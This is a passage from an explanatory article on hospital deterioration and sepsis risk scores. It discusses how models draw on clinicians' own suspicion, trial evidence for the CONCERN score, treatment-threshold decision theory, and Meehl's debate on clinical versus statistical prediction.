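|---|---|---|
| 01:45 | The nurse finds the woman quieter than before | Nothing |
| 02:00 | The nurse takes her vital signs four hours early | Six readings and their time |
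| 02:20 | The nurse phones the night doctor, who orders a lactate test | An order and its time |
| 03:10 | The laboratory reports the lactate | A normal result |
| 05:00 | The nurse takes her vital signs again | Six more readings, the third set in seven hours |

Patients in the developers' data who had a lactate test ordered in the middle of the night got worse more often than the others, so such an order raises the score. The woman's score climbs from 47 to 67 partly because of her breathing and pulse, and partly because two people were worried about her. The software alerts the night doctor at five o'clock, but by then the doctor has known about her since 2:20.

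The patient's lactate was normal, but the order for the test still raises the score. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that this could mislead a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The doctor then sees a high score that comes from her own order, and may start looking for a problem that would explain it.

Leaving orders out of the model only partly solves the problem. NEWS2 uses only bedside readings, but the record shows the woman's total of 5 at 2 a.m. only because the nurse went to her early. If the nurse had waited for the routine round, it would have shown 0 until 6 a.m.

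### How well orders predict on their own

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare*, examined this effect for 272 common laboratory tests, using a year of records from all 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite their finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count had, on average, better three-year survival than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour.

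According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time a test is ordered predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The review explains that hospital staff collect most blood samples in the early morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later. Samples taken at other times are more likely to come from patients with worrying signs.

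Sicker patients also have more data in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, using the grade that anaesthetists assign for general health. Patients in grade 4, who have severe illness, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients in grade 1, and almost seven times as many days with drug orders. A model could learn something about how ill a patient is from the number of entries alone.

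Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well models performed using only patients' demographic details, facts about the admission and billing entries from the first day. Their data covered 42.9 million hospital stays of more than one day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. For one patient with a heart attack, the bill listed two blood cultures, two tests for troponin (a marker of heart damage), a chest X-ray and aspirin, but no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers compared their models with published ones that used the full records of 216,221 patients.

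| Outcome | AUROC, billing data | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The billing models came fairly close to the full-record models, even though their data stopped at midnight on the first day. A patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of information to the billing models, whereas the full-record models had 24 hours. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that full-record models with similar accuracy may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model should outperform the billing models before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

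The evidence that these models repeat what clinicians already suspect is indirect. Illness affects both a patient's readings and the doctors' orders, so a model using only the readings could be about as accurate as one using only the orders. Demographic and admission details alone also provided most of the predictive information, and some of these, such as age, don't reflect a clinician's judgment. The study does show that a high AUROC doesn't prove a model has learned anything from the patient's physiology.

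A further experiment suggests that the models based their predictions on staff behaviour. A model trained only on patients with heart attacks predicted their outcomes better than the general model, although the general model had far more data. The researchers think the same order can mean different things in different patients. A troponin test is routine for someone with chest pain, but for someone recovering from a hip operation it may mean that staff have a new worry.

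### Why this isn't data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model uses information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction. A typical example is a diagnosis code assigned after discharge but used to "predict" events on day two. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish leakage from dependence on clinicians' existing judgment. A developer can prevent leakage by using only what staff could see in the record at the moment of prediction. The woman's lactate order meets that requirement because at 5 a.m. it had been visible for more than two and a half hours.

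Whether the order is a good input depends on what the hospital wants from the score. It may work well for ranking patients whom staff are already investigating. But if the hospital wants a warning before anyone has noticed a problem, the order will be missing for the patients who need that warning. Yang and colleagues add that such gaps may occur where resources are short or staff are slow to recognize illness. A change in routine can also make the order misleading. If a hospital starts testing lactate in every new patient, the order no longer indicates concern, but an older model will still add to everyone's score.

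To test a model on the period before clinicians recognize a problem, researchers need to know when they recognized it, but nobody records the moment a nurse starts to worry. Researchers instead use a recognition proxy, a recorded act that they treat as the first sign of suspicion. Yang and colleagues compare several. A note such as "suspected bile leak" is the most direct evidence of suspicion, but staff write notes inconsistently and often late. Test orders have clear times, but some are part of routine screening. Antibiotics or a move to intensive care usually come later, after a decision, and diagnosis codes can lag by days.

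Any proxy for clinicians' suspicion misses some of it. If the lactate order is the proxy, the woman's recognition time is 2:20, so her 2 a.m. readings count as information from before recognition, even though the nurse took them because she was already worried.

### Sepsis scores before treatment

Studies that test sepsis models up to the moment when a patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria may include many hours in which clinicians already suspect sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read case descriptions drawn from eight real patients with sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 time. The second sepsis model's correct flags came a median of 1.9 hours before that time at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth. The survey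 and the model involved different patients, and sepsis is probably easier to spot in a case that a researcher has asked you to read than in one of twenty patients on a shift, but a flag raised before the Sepsis-3 time may still come after the clinician suspects sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how well the first Epic sepsis model predicted sepsis before treatment began. The study covered 77,582 patients, with a new prediction every 20 minutes, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.62 when the researchers included all predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, but fell to 0.47 when they excluded predictions made after the first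 sign that clinicians were planning treatment. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) describes the model's accuracy before that first sign as no better than a coin toss.

The confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.48, so the model did slightly worse than chance. That is odd, and the cut could partly explain it. If the cut shortens the record only for patients with sepsis, those patients have fewer chances to reach a high score than patients whose whole stay remains in the analysis.

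Wong and colleagues ran a similar check on the second model at their four health systems. Their proxy was the earliest order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture of blood or another body fluid.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC up to the Sepsis-3 time | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC up to the earliest order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median hours from a correct flag to the earliest order | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

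The range for the second model moved only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, while the first model lost 0.15 in Kamran's study. The two drops don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that Epic has almost fixed the problem. The teams studied different patients and used different signs that clinicians had recognized sepsis. When Wong and colleagues found no relevant order before the Sepsis-3 time, they kept that time as the cut-off. Nothing changed for those patients, which makes the average drop smaller.

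The second model's live alerts could also have affected the proxy. If an alert at 3:00 leads a doctor to order a lactate test at 3:20, the analysis counts this as 20 minutes' warning. The alert may help the patient, but the 20 minutes don't show that the doctor would otherwise have missed the sepsis.

Yang and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Cutting the record at a proxy changes which predictions remain, how far in advance they are made and how common sepsis is among them, so the difference in AUROC before and after the cut doesn't measure what share of the accuracy came from clinicians' judgment.

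Wong's study offers a better comparison, because the first model ran in the background on the same patients. The second model also outperformed the first before recognition, and Wong and colleagues report that only the second kept a moderate level of performance at that stage. The comparison may still favor the second model slightly, because it generated the alerts and each health system had tuned it to its own patients. The second model very probably provides some information before the first order, but how much of it would be new to the bedside nurse is unknown.

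Finding that out would take more than a proxy. Yang and colleagues propose that expert reviewers judge the record as it stood at each moment, without seeing what happened later or what the model predicted. In their example, reviewers decide whether a patient on the third day after pancreatic surgery is recovering as expected, using only the drain output, laboratory results and observations available by 6 a.m. If the model flags the patient after the reviewers judge that recovery has gone wrong but before the first recorded suspicion, it is reasonable to credit the model with detecting the problem first. The article reports no original data, and the review would be laborious.

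### A score that uses nurses' concern on purpose

A score built on clinicians' concern may still be useful, because the people caring for a patient don't all know the same things. A nurse may have been uneasy for hours before a doctor hears about it.

In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of clinicians' concern in 1.5 million pager messages between staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They excluded messages from the last three hours before a deterioration so that the model couldn't just rely on calls for help. For predicting deterioration within 12 hours, the AUROC was 0.72 for the messages alone, 0.77 for the Epic Deterioration Index and 0.80 for the two together. The gain over the index is small, and the confidence intervals overlap.

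In the Vanderbilt data, the combined model predicted cardiac arrest better than rapid response calls, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.73 at 12 hours. This suggests that the messages did more than reveal their senders' plans to call the rapid response team. Staff make these calls themselves, and the calls accounted for about half of the deteriorations, but a model that mainly detected plans to make them should have predicted them best.

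CONCERN goes further and bases its score on nurses' behaviour. The name stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). The model looks for care beyond the usual routine. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti (2024) gives the examples of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires it every six, and one who withholds a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a patient's pulse is about 60 when it is usually about 90. A check at an unusual hour can also count for more.

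The software updates the score every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list. Every nurse, doctor and other prescriber on the team can see the icon and click on it to view the factors behind the score and its recent trend. The nurse who did the extra checks learns little from a red icon, but a doctor who has not been to the bedside may learn a good deal.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested whether this helps patients. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems in the north-eastern United States to have the icon or not. The trial ran for a year in each system between October 2020 and October 2022 and covered 60,893 hospital encounters.

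| | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unexpected moves to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

The ratios are hazard ratios, which compare how fast events occur among patients still at risk. The hazard of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The average stay was about 9% shorter (158 hours instead of 173), although the preprint's summary gives 11.2%.

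Rossetti and colleagues think doctors moved patients to intensive care earlier, while treatment could still change the course of the illness. This would explain why transfers rose while deaths fell. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who admires the trial, asks whether some of those rescues would ever have been needed. The trial can't show whether any individual patient's rescue was.

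A fall of a third in deaths is a very large effect for a coloured icon, and several features of the trial make its exact size uncertain. The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first adverse event. The 181 deaths therefore exclude patients who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there, and CONCERN units had more of these moves. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the CONCERN group had about 133 fewer deaths but only 58 more transfers than it would have had at the raw rates in usual care.

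The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the outcomes. A red icon might lead a doctor to discuss such an order with a very sick patient, so these exclusions could have been more common on CONCERN units.

NEJM Clinician reports death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% with usual care, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. These rates are unadjusted, and random assignment had put 12 of the 21 intensive care units in the usual-care group. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted the hazard ratio for time in intensive care, so it is the more reliable figure. Because patients moved between units with and without the icon, the researchers dropped an additional planned comparison of whole units and assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

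The trial compared CONCERN with no icon. It is good evidence that a score built on concern can be useful, but even if the benefit is as large as reported, it doesn't show that concern is a better basis for a score than physiology. A display of vital-sign scores, introduced with the same staff training and visible to the same people, might have saved lives too.

Using the score elsewhere may be harder. Gleason points out that charting habits vary between hospitals, between units and even between nurses on one unit. On a busy shift, nurses may take vital signs on time but enter them much later. They might also start to chart differently once they know that charting affects the score. Rossetti's team had allowed for new versions of the model every three months for this reason, but an interim check showed that they weren't needed. A harder problem is that CONCERN could show green for a patient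 because he is well or because his nurse has been too busy with someone else to check him twice.

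## Prediction and judgment as separate parts of a decision

Suppose a hospital had a score with none of these problems. It would not depend on the staff's own suspicions, and of every 100 patients it put at a 12% risk, 12 would deteriorate. The night doctor would still have to decide what to do about a patient with a 12% risk.

Three economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, split such a decision into two parts. Somebody has to choose an action x while the state of the world, θ, is uncertain. Prediction supplies the probability of each state given a signal s, such as a risk score. Judgment supplies u(x, θ), the worth of each action in each state. The best action is the one with the highest worth on average:

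choose the x that maximizes Σ P(θ | s) × u(x, θ), summed over every state θ

Textbook decision theory assumes that the utility u of each action in each state is known. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that people have to work it out, which takes time and effort. "Judgment" here means judgment about values, not the ability to predict the future.

In one of their examples, from radiology, a program reports that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. To decide whether to do a biopsy, someone also has to judge how good or bad a biopsy would be in each of the three cases, and how good or bad it would be to leave the mass alone. The economists leave open whether the radiologist or someone who meets the patient later should make this judgment.

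Their simplest model shows how little a prediction is worth without the other part. There are two states, the first with probability μ. A safe action always pays S. A risky action pays either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. A person who hasn't yet thought about it gives the risky action the same chance v of paying R in either state, so its expected payoff is

μ(vR + (1 − v)r) + (1 − μ)(vR + (1 − v)r) = vR + (1 − v)r

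μ no longer appears in the expression, so this person should do the same thing whatever the forecast. A doctor is in roughly this position when she knows for certain that a patient will need a ventilator but has no idea whether the patient would want one. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, as long as the judgment isn't too difficult.

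### Deriving the treatment threshold

*Therapeutic Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1975) gave doctors a formula for combining prediction and judgment. It calculates how probable a disease must be before treating it is better than leaving it alone. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation, which starts with four possible results, each with a number U for how good it is.

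| | Patient needs the action | Patient does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U₁ | U₂ |
| Don't act | U₃ | U₄ |

If p is the probability that the patient needs the action, the two options are worth, on average:

- acting: pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂
- not acting: pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄

Let B = U₁ − U₃, the net benefit of acting on a patient who needed it, and H = U₄ − U₂, the net harm of acting on one who did not. Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Rearranging gives the threshold:

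act when p > H / (H + B)

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H), so doubling both doesn't change it. The score provides the probability p but not B or H, and setting a value for B also means assuming that the action helps.

### One score, opposite actions

Suppose a well-calibrated model puts the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia at a 12% risk of deteriorating. The night doctor could examine her or move her to intensive care at once. An unnecessary examination would disturb her sleep and take twenty minutes of the doctor's time. Suppose a necessary examination does 20 times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm. An unnecessary move would do more harm, because it would expose her to noise, lines in her arms and a real chance of confusion, so suppose the same ratio for a move is only 4.

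| | Visit the bedside | Move to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 4 |
| H | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold, H/(H + B) | 1/21, about 5% | 1/5, or 20% |
| Average gain at a 12% risk | 0.12 × 20 − 0.88 × 1 = +1.52 | 0.12 × 4 − 0.88 × 1 = −0.40 |
| Decision | Go | Leave her on the ward |

Each column uses its own unit of harm, so the two gains can't be compared. The same 12% supports acting in one column and not in the other, and improving the model would not remove that difference. Both decisions depend on an accurate probability. If her real risk were 25%, she should move.

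The lowest risk that justifies treatment can also differ between two patients who face the same choice. In *When should an effective treatment be used?*, Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001) express a patient's values as a threshold "number needed to treat", the largest number of people one would treat to prevent one event. The lowest risk that justifies treatment is then 1 divided by the product of that number and the treatment's relative risk reduction. If a drug cuts the risk by a quarter, a patient who would accept 50 people treated for one event prevented should take it at any risk above 1/(50 × 0.25), which is 8%. A patient who minds the side effects more, and would accept only 20, needs a risk above 20%. If both patients have a 12% risk, only the first should take the drug.

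A doctor can often test further before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added this option, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. A bedside visit works much like a test. For the woman at 12%, it may reveal something that raises her estimated risk above 20% or lowers it well below 5%.

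### The values in a preset alert threshold

The formula can also be used to work out B/H from a threshold. If someone deliberately acts on every patient above a risk of t and on nobody below it, then B/H must equal (1 − t)/t. Choosing a 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unneeded actions for each needed one, while choosing a 20% threshold means accepting up to 4.

When Byrd's team tested the Epic index in Minnesota, 2% of flags were right at the lowest threshold and 10% at the highest. A hospital that visited every flagged patient would be judging that one useful visit justifies at least 49 useless ones at the lowest threshold, and at least 9 at the highest. These are minimums because patients just above the threshold presumably had a lower risk than the average flagged patient. Either judgment could be reasonable, but a committee that picks a threshold because it catches half the cases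 has taken a position on the ratio without discussing it.

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) separates the two roles for this reason. The rule that turns a probability into an action also needs parameters that don't depend on the prediction, and the model's builder has no special authority over them. The analysis also assumes that the decision-maker faces a long series of decisions of the same kind. An alert threshold relies on the same assumption, because it applies one B and one H to everyone on the ward, including the patient who dreads intensive care and the patient who would accept any treatment. A staff shortage can also be a reason to change the threshold, since each wasted visit then deprives another patient of a useful one.

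The right threshold also depends on the action it triggers. The woman's risk is high enough to justify a visit but not a transfer, so the hospital can't correctly set the threshold for a red marker that means only "high risk" until it specifies what staff should do when they see the marker.

### The older debate about clinical judgment

Much of the argument over whether doctors should defer to scores uses "judgment" differently, to mean the predictions clinicians make in their heads. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe this clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues. They contrast it with the mechanical method, in which an equation or other fixed procedure combines the data. A doctor who says "she'll be in intensive care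 by morning" is making a prediction, but if he adds "and she would hate that", he is also considering the patient's values.

The psychologist Paul Meehl shaped the debate with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). As Recht (2025) reconstructs it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl's comparison of clinicians with formulas was narrower than its reputation suggests. It applied only to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, and it required the clinician and the formula to have the same information. That information could include an interviewer's impressions if someone wrote them down in a form the formula could use, because Meehl was comparing ways of combining evidence, not ways of gathering it. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

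The earliest study Meehl found was from 1928, and its formula was about as simple as NEWS2. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist working with the Illinois parole board, listed 21 factors such as age, type of offence and work history, and gave each man one point for every factor in his favour. One of the 68 men with 16 or more points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then compared the method's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men.

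| | Right about men they expected to succeed | Right about men they expected to fail |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Points formula | 86% | 51% |

The formula matched or beat both psychiatrists, even though they could also answer "uncertain" and it had to classify every man. Meehl kept collecting such comparisons for the rest of his career, and the formulas seldom did worse than the clinicians.

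*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht gives one breakdown in which the formula was ahead by at least five percentage points in 46% of the studies, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were ahead by at least five points in fewer than 6%. He also summarizes a later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), which covered 48 predictions. The statistical method did better in 52% of these, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in the rest.

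The evidence comparing clinicians' judgment with formulas is unusually consistent, though in many of the comparisons the two did about equally well. It doesn't establish that any particular formula, such as the first Epic sepsis model, predicts well. These comparisons also cannot show what happens when a clinician sees a formula's prediction and then decides for herself.

### Why formulas usually win at prediction

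Before there was much data, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected in principle to applying group statistics to individuals. He argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He will or he won't, and the causes lie in his own life. By the same reasoning, the woman with pneumonia doesn't have a 12% chance of deteriorating. The statistician Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection by writing that if patients are too unique for statistics to be useful, then the doctor's experience is useless as well, since it too consists of what happened to other patients. Recht places Meehl between the two men but nearer to Hill.

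Recht argues that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee these results. Suppose 100 patients have identical records in everything the model uses, and 12 of them will deteriorate. The formula and the clinician must each predict yes or no for every patient, and are scored on the share they get right. A formula fitted to past patients predicts no for all 100 and gets 88 right. A clinician who has only the same record can't do better. If she picks 12 patients who seem worse, with nothing real to distinguish them, she will be right about 1 or 2 of the 12 and miss 10 or 11 others who deteriorate, for a total of about 79 correct predictions. For patients with the same data, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them, which a formula estimates by counting past cases. The argument holds only if the future resembles the past and there are enough past patients to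 count.

A contest of prediction also needs somebody to set the scoring rule in advance, and that choice involves values. Predicting "no" for all 100 patients gives the best accuracy but misses all 12 who deteriorate. If a miss carries 20 penalty points and a false alarm carries 1, as in the bedside example, predicting "no" for everyone totals 240 points and predicting "yes" for everyone totals 88. Under this rule "yes" is the better answer, even though the frequency of deterioration is still 12%.

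### The broken leg

The best argument for the clinician is that she has information the formula lacks. Meehl himself gave the famous example. A table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the table, which doesn't include injuries.

Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, but replied that one can count how often they are right. Suppose a colleague of the professor makes predictions for 100 Fridays, on ten of which he stays at home. She overrides the table on 20 of them, for a broken leg, a cold, a pile of exams or a bad mood. Eight of these overrides are correct, so she catches eight of his ten absences, but she gets only 86 of the 100 predictions right, while the table alone gets 90. To beat the table, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides. Easily recognized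 exceptions such as broken legs are rare, but people who look for exceptions find many, because colds and bad moods are common.

On a ward, missing a sick patient and examining a well one seldom do equal harm. If examining a patient is worthwhile at any risk above 5%, a nurse who asks the doctor to see an unflagged patient needs to be right only about one time in 20. A study of accuracy could count most of her requests as errors even though they helped her patients overall. Ignoring a flag is harder to justify, because what she knows about the patient has to bring the risk below 5%. So a finding that overrides reduce accuracy doesn't by itself show that clinicians should stop making them.

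### Testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) offer some of the best medical evidence that doctors who depart from a good formula do worse. They trained a model to predict heart attacks in emergency department patients, then looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions didn't match the predicted risk. A mismatch could mean that the doctor had made a mistake or had information that wasn't in the model's data. They used patients' later outcomes to distinguish the two.

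The researchers found that doctors tested both too much and too little. Doctors tested many patients whom the model put at low risk and who got no benefit from the test. They also left high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious cardiac events or died. The researchers confirmed the pattern by comparing shifts that tested more with shifts that tested less, a useful comparison because patients don't choose a shift by how readily its staff order tests. The doctors seemed to judge risk too simply and to give too much weight to symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

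A doctor's values affect the threshold of risk at which they order a test. A cautious doctor sets a lower threshold and tests more people than one who worries about needless procedures, but both should start with the patients at highest risk. If doctors test someone at low risk while sending someone at high risk home, most of the problem is therefore probably in their predictions rather than their values. This inference is weaker if the patients differed in what they wanted or could tolerate, because their thresholds should then have differed too.

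The doctors in this study never saw the model's output, so strictly they weren't overriding it, but the study still adds to Meehl's evidence in favor of statistical prediction. Where a hospital has tested a score on its own patients and found it accurate, a doctor with no specific fact to add should generally take the probability from the score and not from her impression. Even if she fully accepts that probability, she still has to decide whether to act at 5% or at 20%. Counting tests on low-risk patients as wasted also requires a judgment about how much a rare missed heart attack matters.

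### Where prediction and values run together

The formula is usually the better source for p, while B and H come from elsewhere. The first difficulty with this division is that defining the outcome also involves value judgments. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk on the heart attack research, Obermeyer points out that a heart attack is easy to define in the body, as a blockage in the coronary arteries that kills muscle, but that a model needs a variable. It could be a raised troponin or a change in the ST segment of the heart tracing. These identify overlapping but different patients, so a developer who chooses between them is partly choosing which patients it would be worst to miss.

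Deterioration scores involve a stronger value judgment because they combine outcomes. eCARTv5, for example, counts a death on the ward and a transfer to intensive care equally. Suppose one patient has a 10% chance of transfer and a 1% chance of dying on the ward, while another has a 5% chance of transfer and a 6% chance of dying on the ward. A perfectly calibrated model gives both of them 11%. Most people would want the doctor to see the second patient first, but the combined score doesn't show that this patient is more likely to die on the ward.

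The threshold formula is also easy to misuse when a score predicts an outcome rather than a disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the original version uses both the probability of a disease and the chance, M, that the disease leads to a bad event. If treatment prevents a share RRR of the bad events and does harm h, the threshold for the probability of disease is h/(RRR × M). A deterioration score predicts the bad event directly, with no separate disease, so a user who also enters the score as M counts the same risk twice.

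Suppose a treatment prevents a quarter of deteriorations and does one hundredth as much harm as a deterioration. Counting her risk twice gives the woman at 12% a treatment threshold of 0.01/(0.25 × 0.12), or 33%, so she would not be treated. The correct threshold is 0.01/0.25, or 4%, so she should be. The formula H/(H + B) gives the same result if B is the net benefit to a patient who would otherwise deteriorate. B is then 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, and 0.01/(0.01 + 0.24) is 4%.

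Djulbegovic and colleagues also let each patient multiply the harm by a weight of her own. If the woman minds the treatment's harms four times as much as the doctor assumed, her threshold rises to 16% and she should decline. This assumes that she has such a weight and could report it. She is feverish and short of breath at five in the morning, and she may never have considered whether she would accept a breathing tube. She might form a view only when the doctor describes what the next two days could be like, and her view might depend on how the doctor describes them. In that case B and H didn't exist when the hospital set its threshold, and the conversation helps to create them.

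The economists' model allows for part of this, since working out payoffs takes effort and people do it only when it seems worthwhile. A rising score can make it worthwhile. For example, a 12% risk of needing intensive care is a good reason to ask her now, while she can still answer. But the effort may also lead people to skip the question. Another theoretical paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), shows that people will hand some decisions to a machine even when human input would improve them. A hospital that sends every patient above a fixed score down the same pathway may be doing this.

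Facts missing from the record remain a difficulty, and they can affect both the prediction and the judgment. The woman's daughter tells the nurse that her mother has been confused since midnight and that, after her last stay in intensive care, she said she would never go back. If confusion missing from the chart is three times as common among patients who deteriorate as among otherwise similar patients who don't, it triples the odds from 0.12/0.88 and raises p from 12% to about 29%. What her mother said about intensive care changes B and H for a transfer. The confusion alone would take her past the 20% threshold for a transfer, but her statement may raise that threshold above 29%.

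A doctor who separates prediction from judgment can tell a colleague which part of the decision she changed and why, and someone can later check whether her adjustments to the risk were right. An adjustment is valid only for information the score doesn't already reflect. If the nurse took the 2 a.m. readings early because the patient seemed muddled, and the model counts early readings as a warning sign, the 12% risk estimate already reflects some of what the daughter reported.

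## High risk does not mean able to benefit

The threshold formula needs B, the net benefit of acting, which a risk score doesn't supply. The 12% for the woman with pneumonia is her risk under whatever care similar past patients got. To know whether moving her to intensive care would help, the doctor would need her risk if she moves and her risk if she stays:

benefit of treatment = risk without it − risk with it

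The risk under usual care, which most scores estimate, mixes the two. If a share q of similar past patients had the treatment, and they were otherwise like those who didn't, then:

risk under usual care = q × risk with treatment + (1 − q) × risk without it

Patients can have the same risk score even if treatment would help them by very different amounts, because the score mixes risk with treatment and risk without it. If half of the patients used to develop the score were treated, a score of 12% fits a patient whose risk is 12% with or without treatment, and also one whose risk is 20% without treatment and 4% with it.

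Here are two invented patients who could have a new treatment that nobody on the ward has had so far.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 40% | 15% |
| Risk with treatment | 39% | 5% |
| Benefit, percentage points | 1 | 10 |
| Patients treated per bad outcome prevented | 100 | 10 |

Ranking by risk puts A ahead of B, even though A's illness may be too advanced for the treatment to reverse, while ranking by benefit puts B first. If a hospital has 100 places and many patients of each kind, it prevents ten bad outcomes by filling the places with patients like B, compared with one if it fills them with patients like A.

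The two rankings agree when a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If it cut risk by a quarter, A's risk would fall by 10 points and B's by less than 4. Cholesterol-lowering drugs follow this pattern at least roughly. Doctors expect them to help everyone, and to help people at high cardiovascular risk more, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). The pattern is less consistent in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) discusses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, but worthwhile for another patient with the same risk of death.

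### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need only a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with one who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Both care about rain, but only the second needs to know whether the action causes it. In their notation π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome:

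dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

The first term is the action's direct benefit at a given level of rain, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second is how much rain matters multiplied by how much the action changes it, so estimating it requires a causal effect. The second term is zero for an umbrella, because it doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance, because it doesn't directly keep anyone dry.

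Doctors give most treatments to a deteriorating patient in order to change the predicted outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for a treatment whose value depends on an outcome it isn't meant to change, and chose hip and knee replacement. Surgery relieves pain for as long as the patient lives, but recovery takes months, so an operation on someone who will die within the year is mostly wasted. They predicted deaths 1 to 12 months after surgery among 98,090 people on Medicare, the US federal insurance for older people. Overall, 4.2% died in that period, compared with 24% of the riskiest tenth. In a simulation for the whole of Medicare, giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible people at middling risk averted 10,512 futile procedures a year. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation averted.

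Even here, Kleinberg and colleagues had to consider the effects of surgery. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused some of them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might benefit most, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections didn't vary significantly with predicted risk. This is reassuring, though these visits only roughly indicate how much a new hip would help.

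### Asthma and pneumonia

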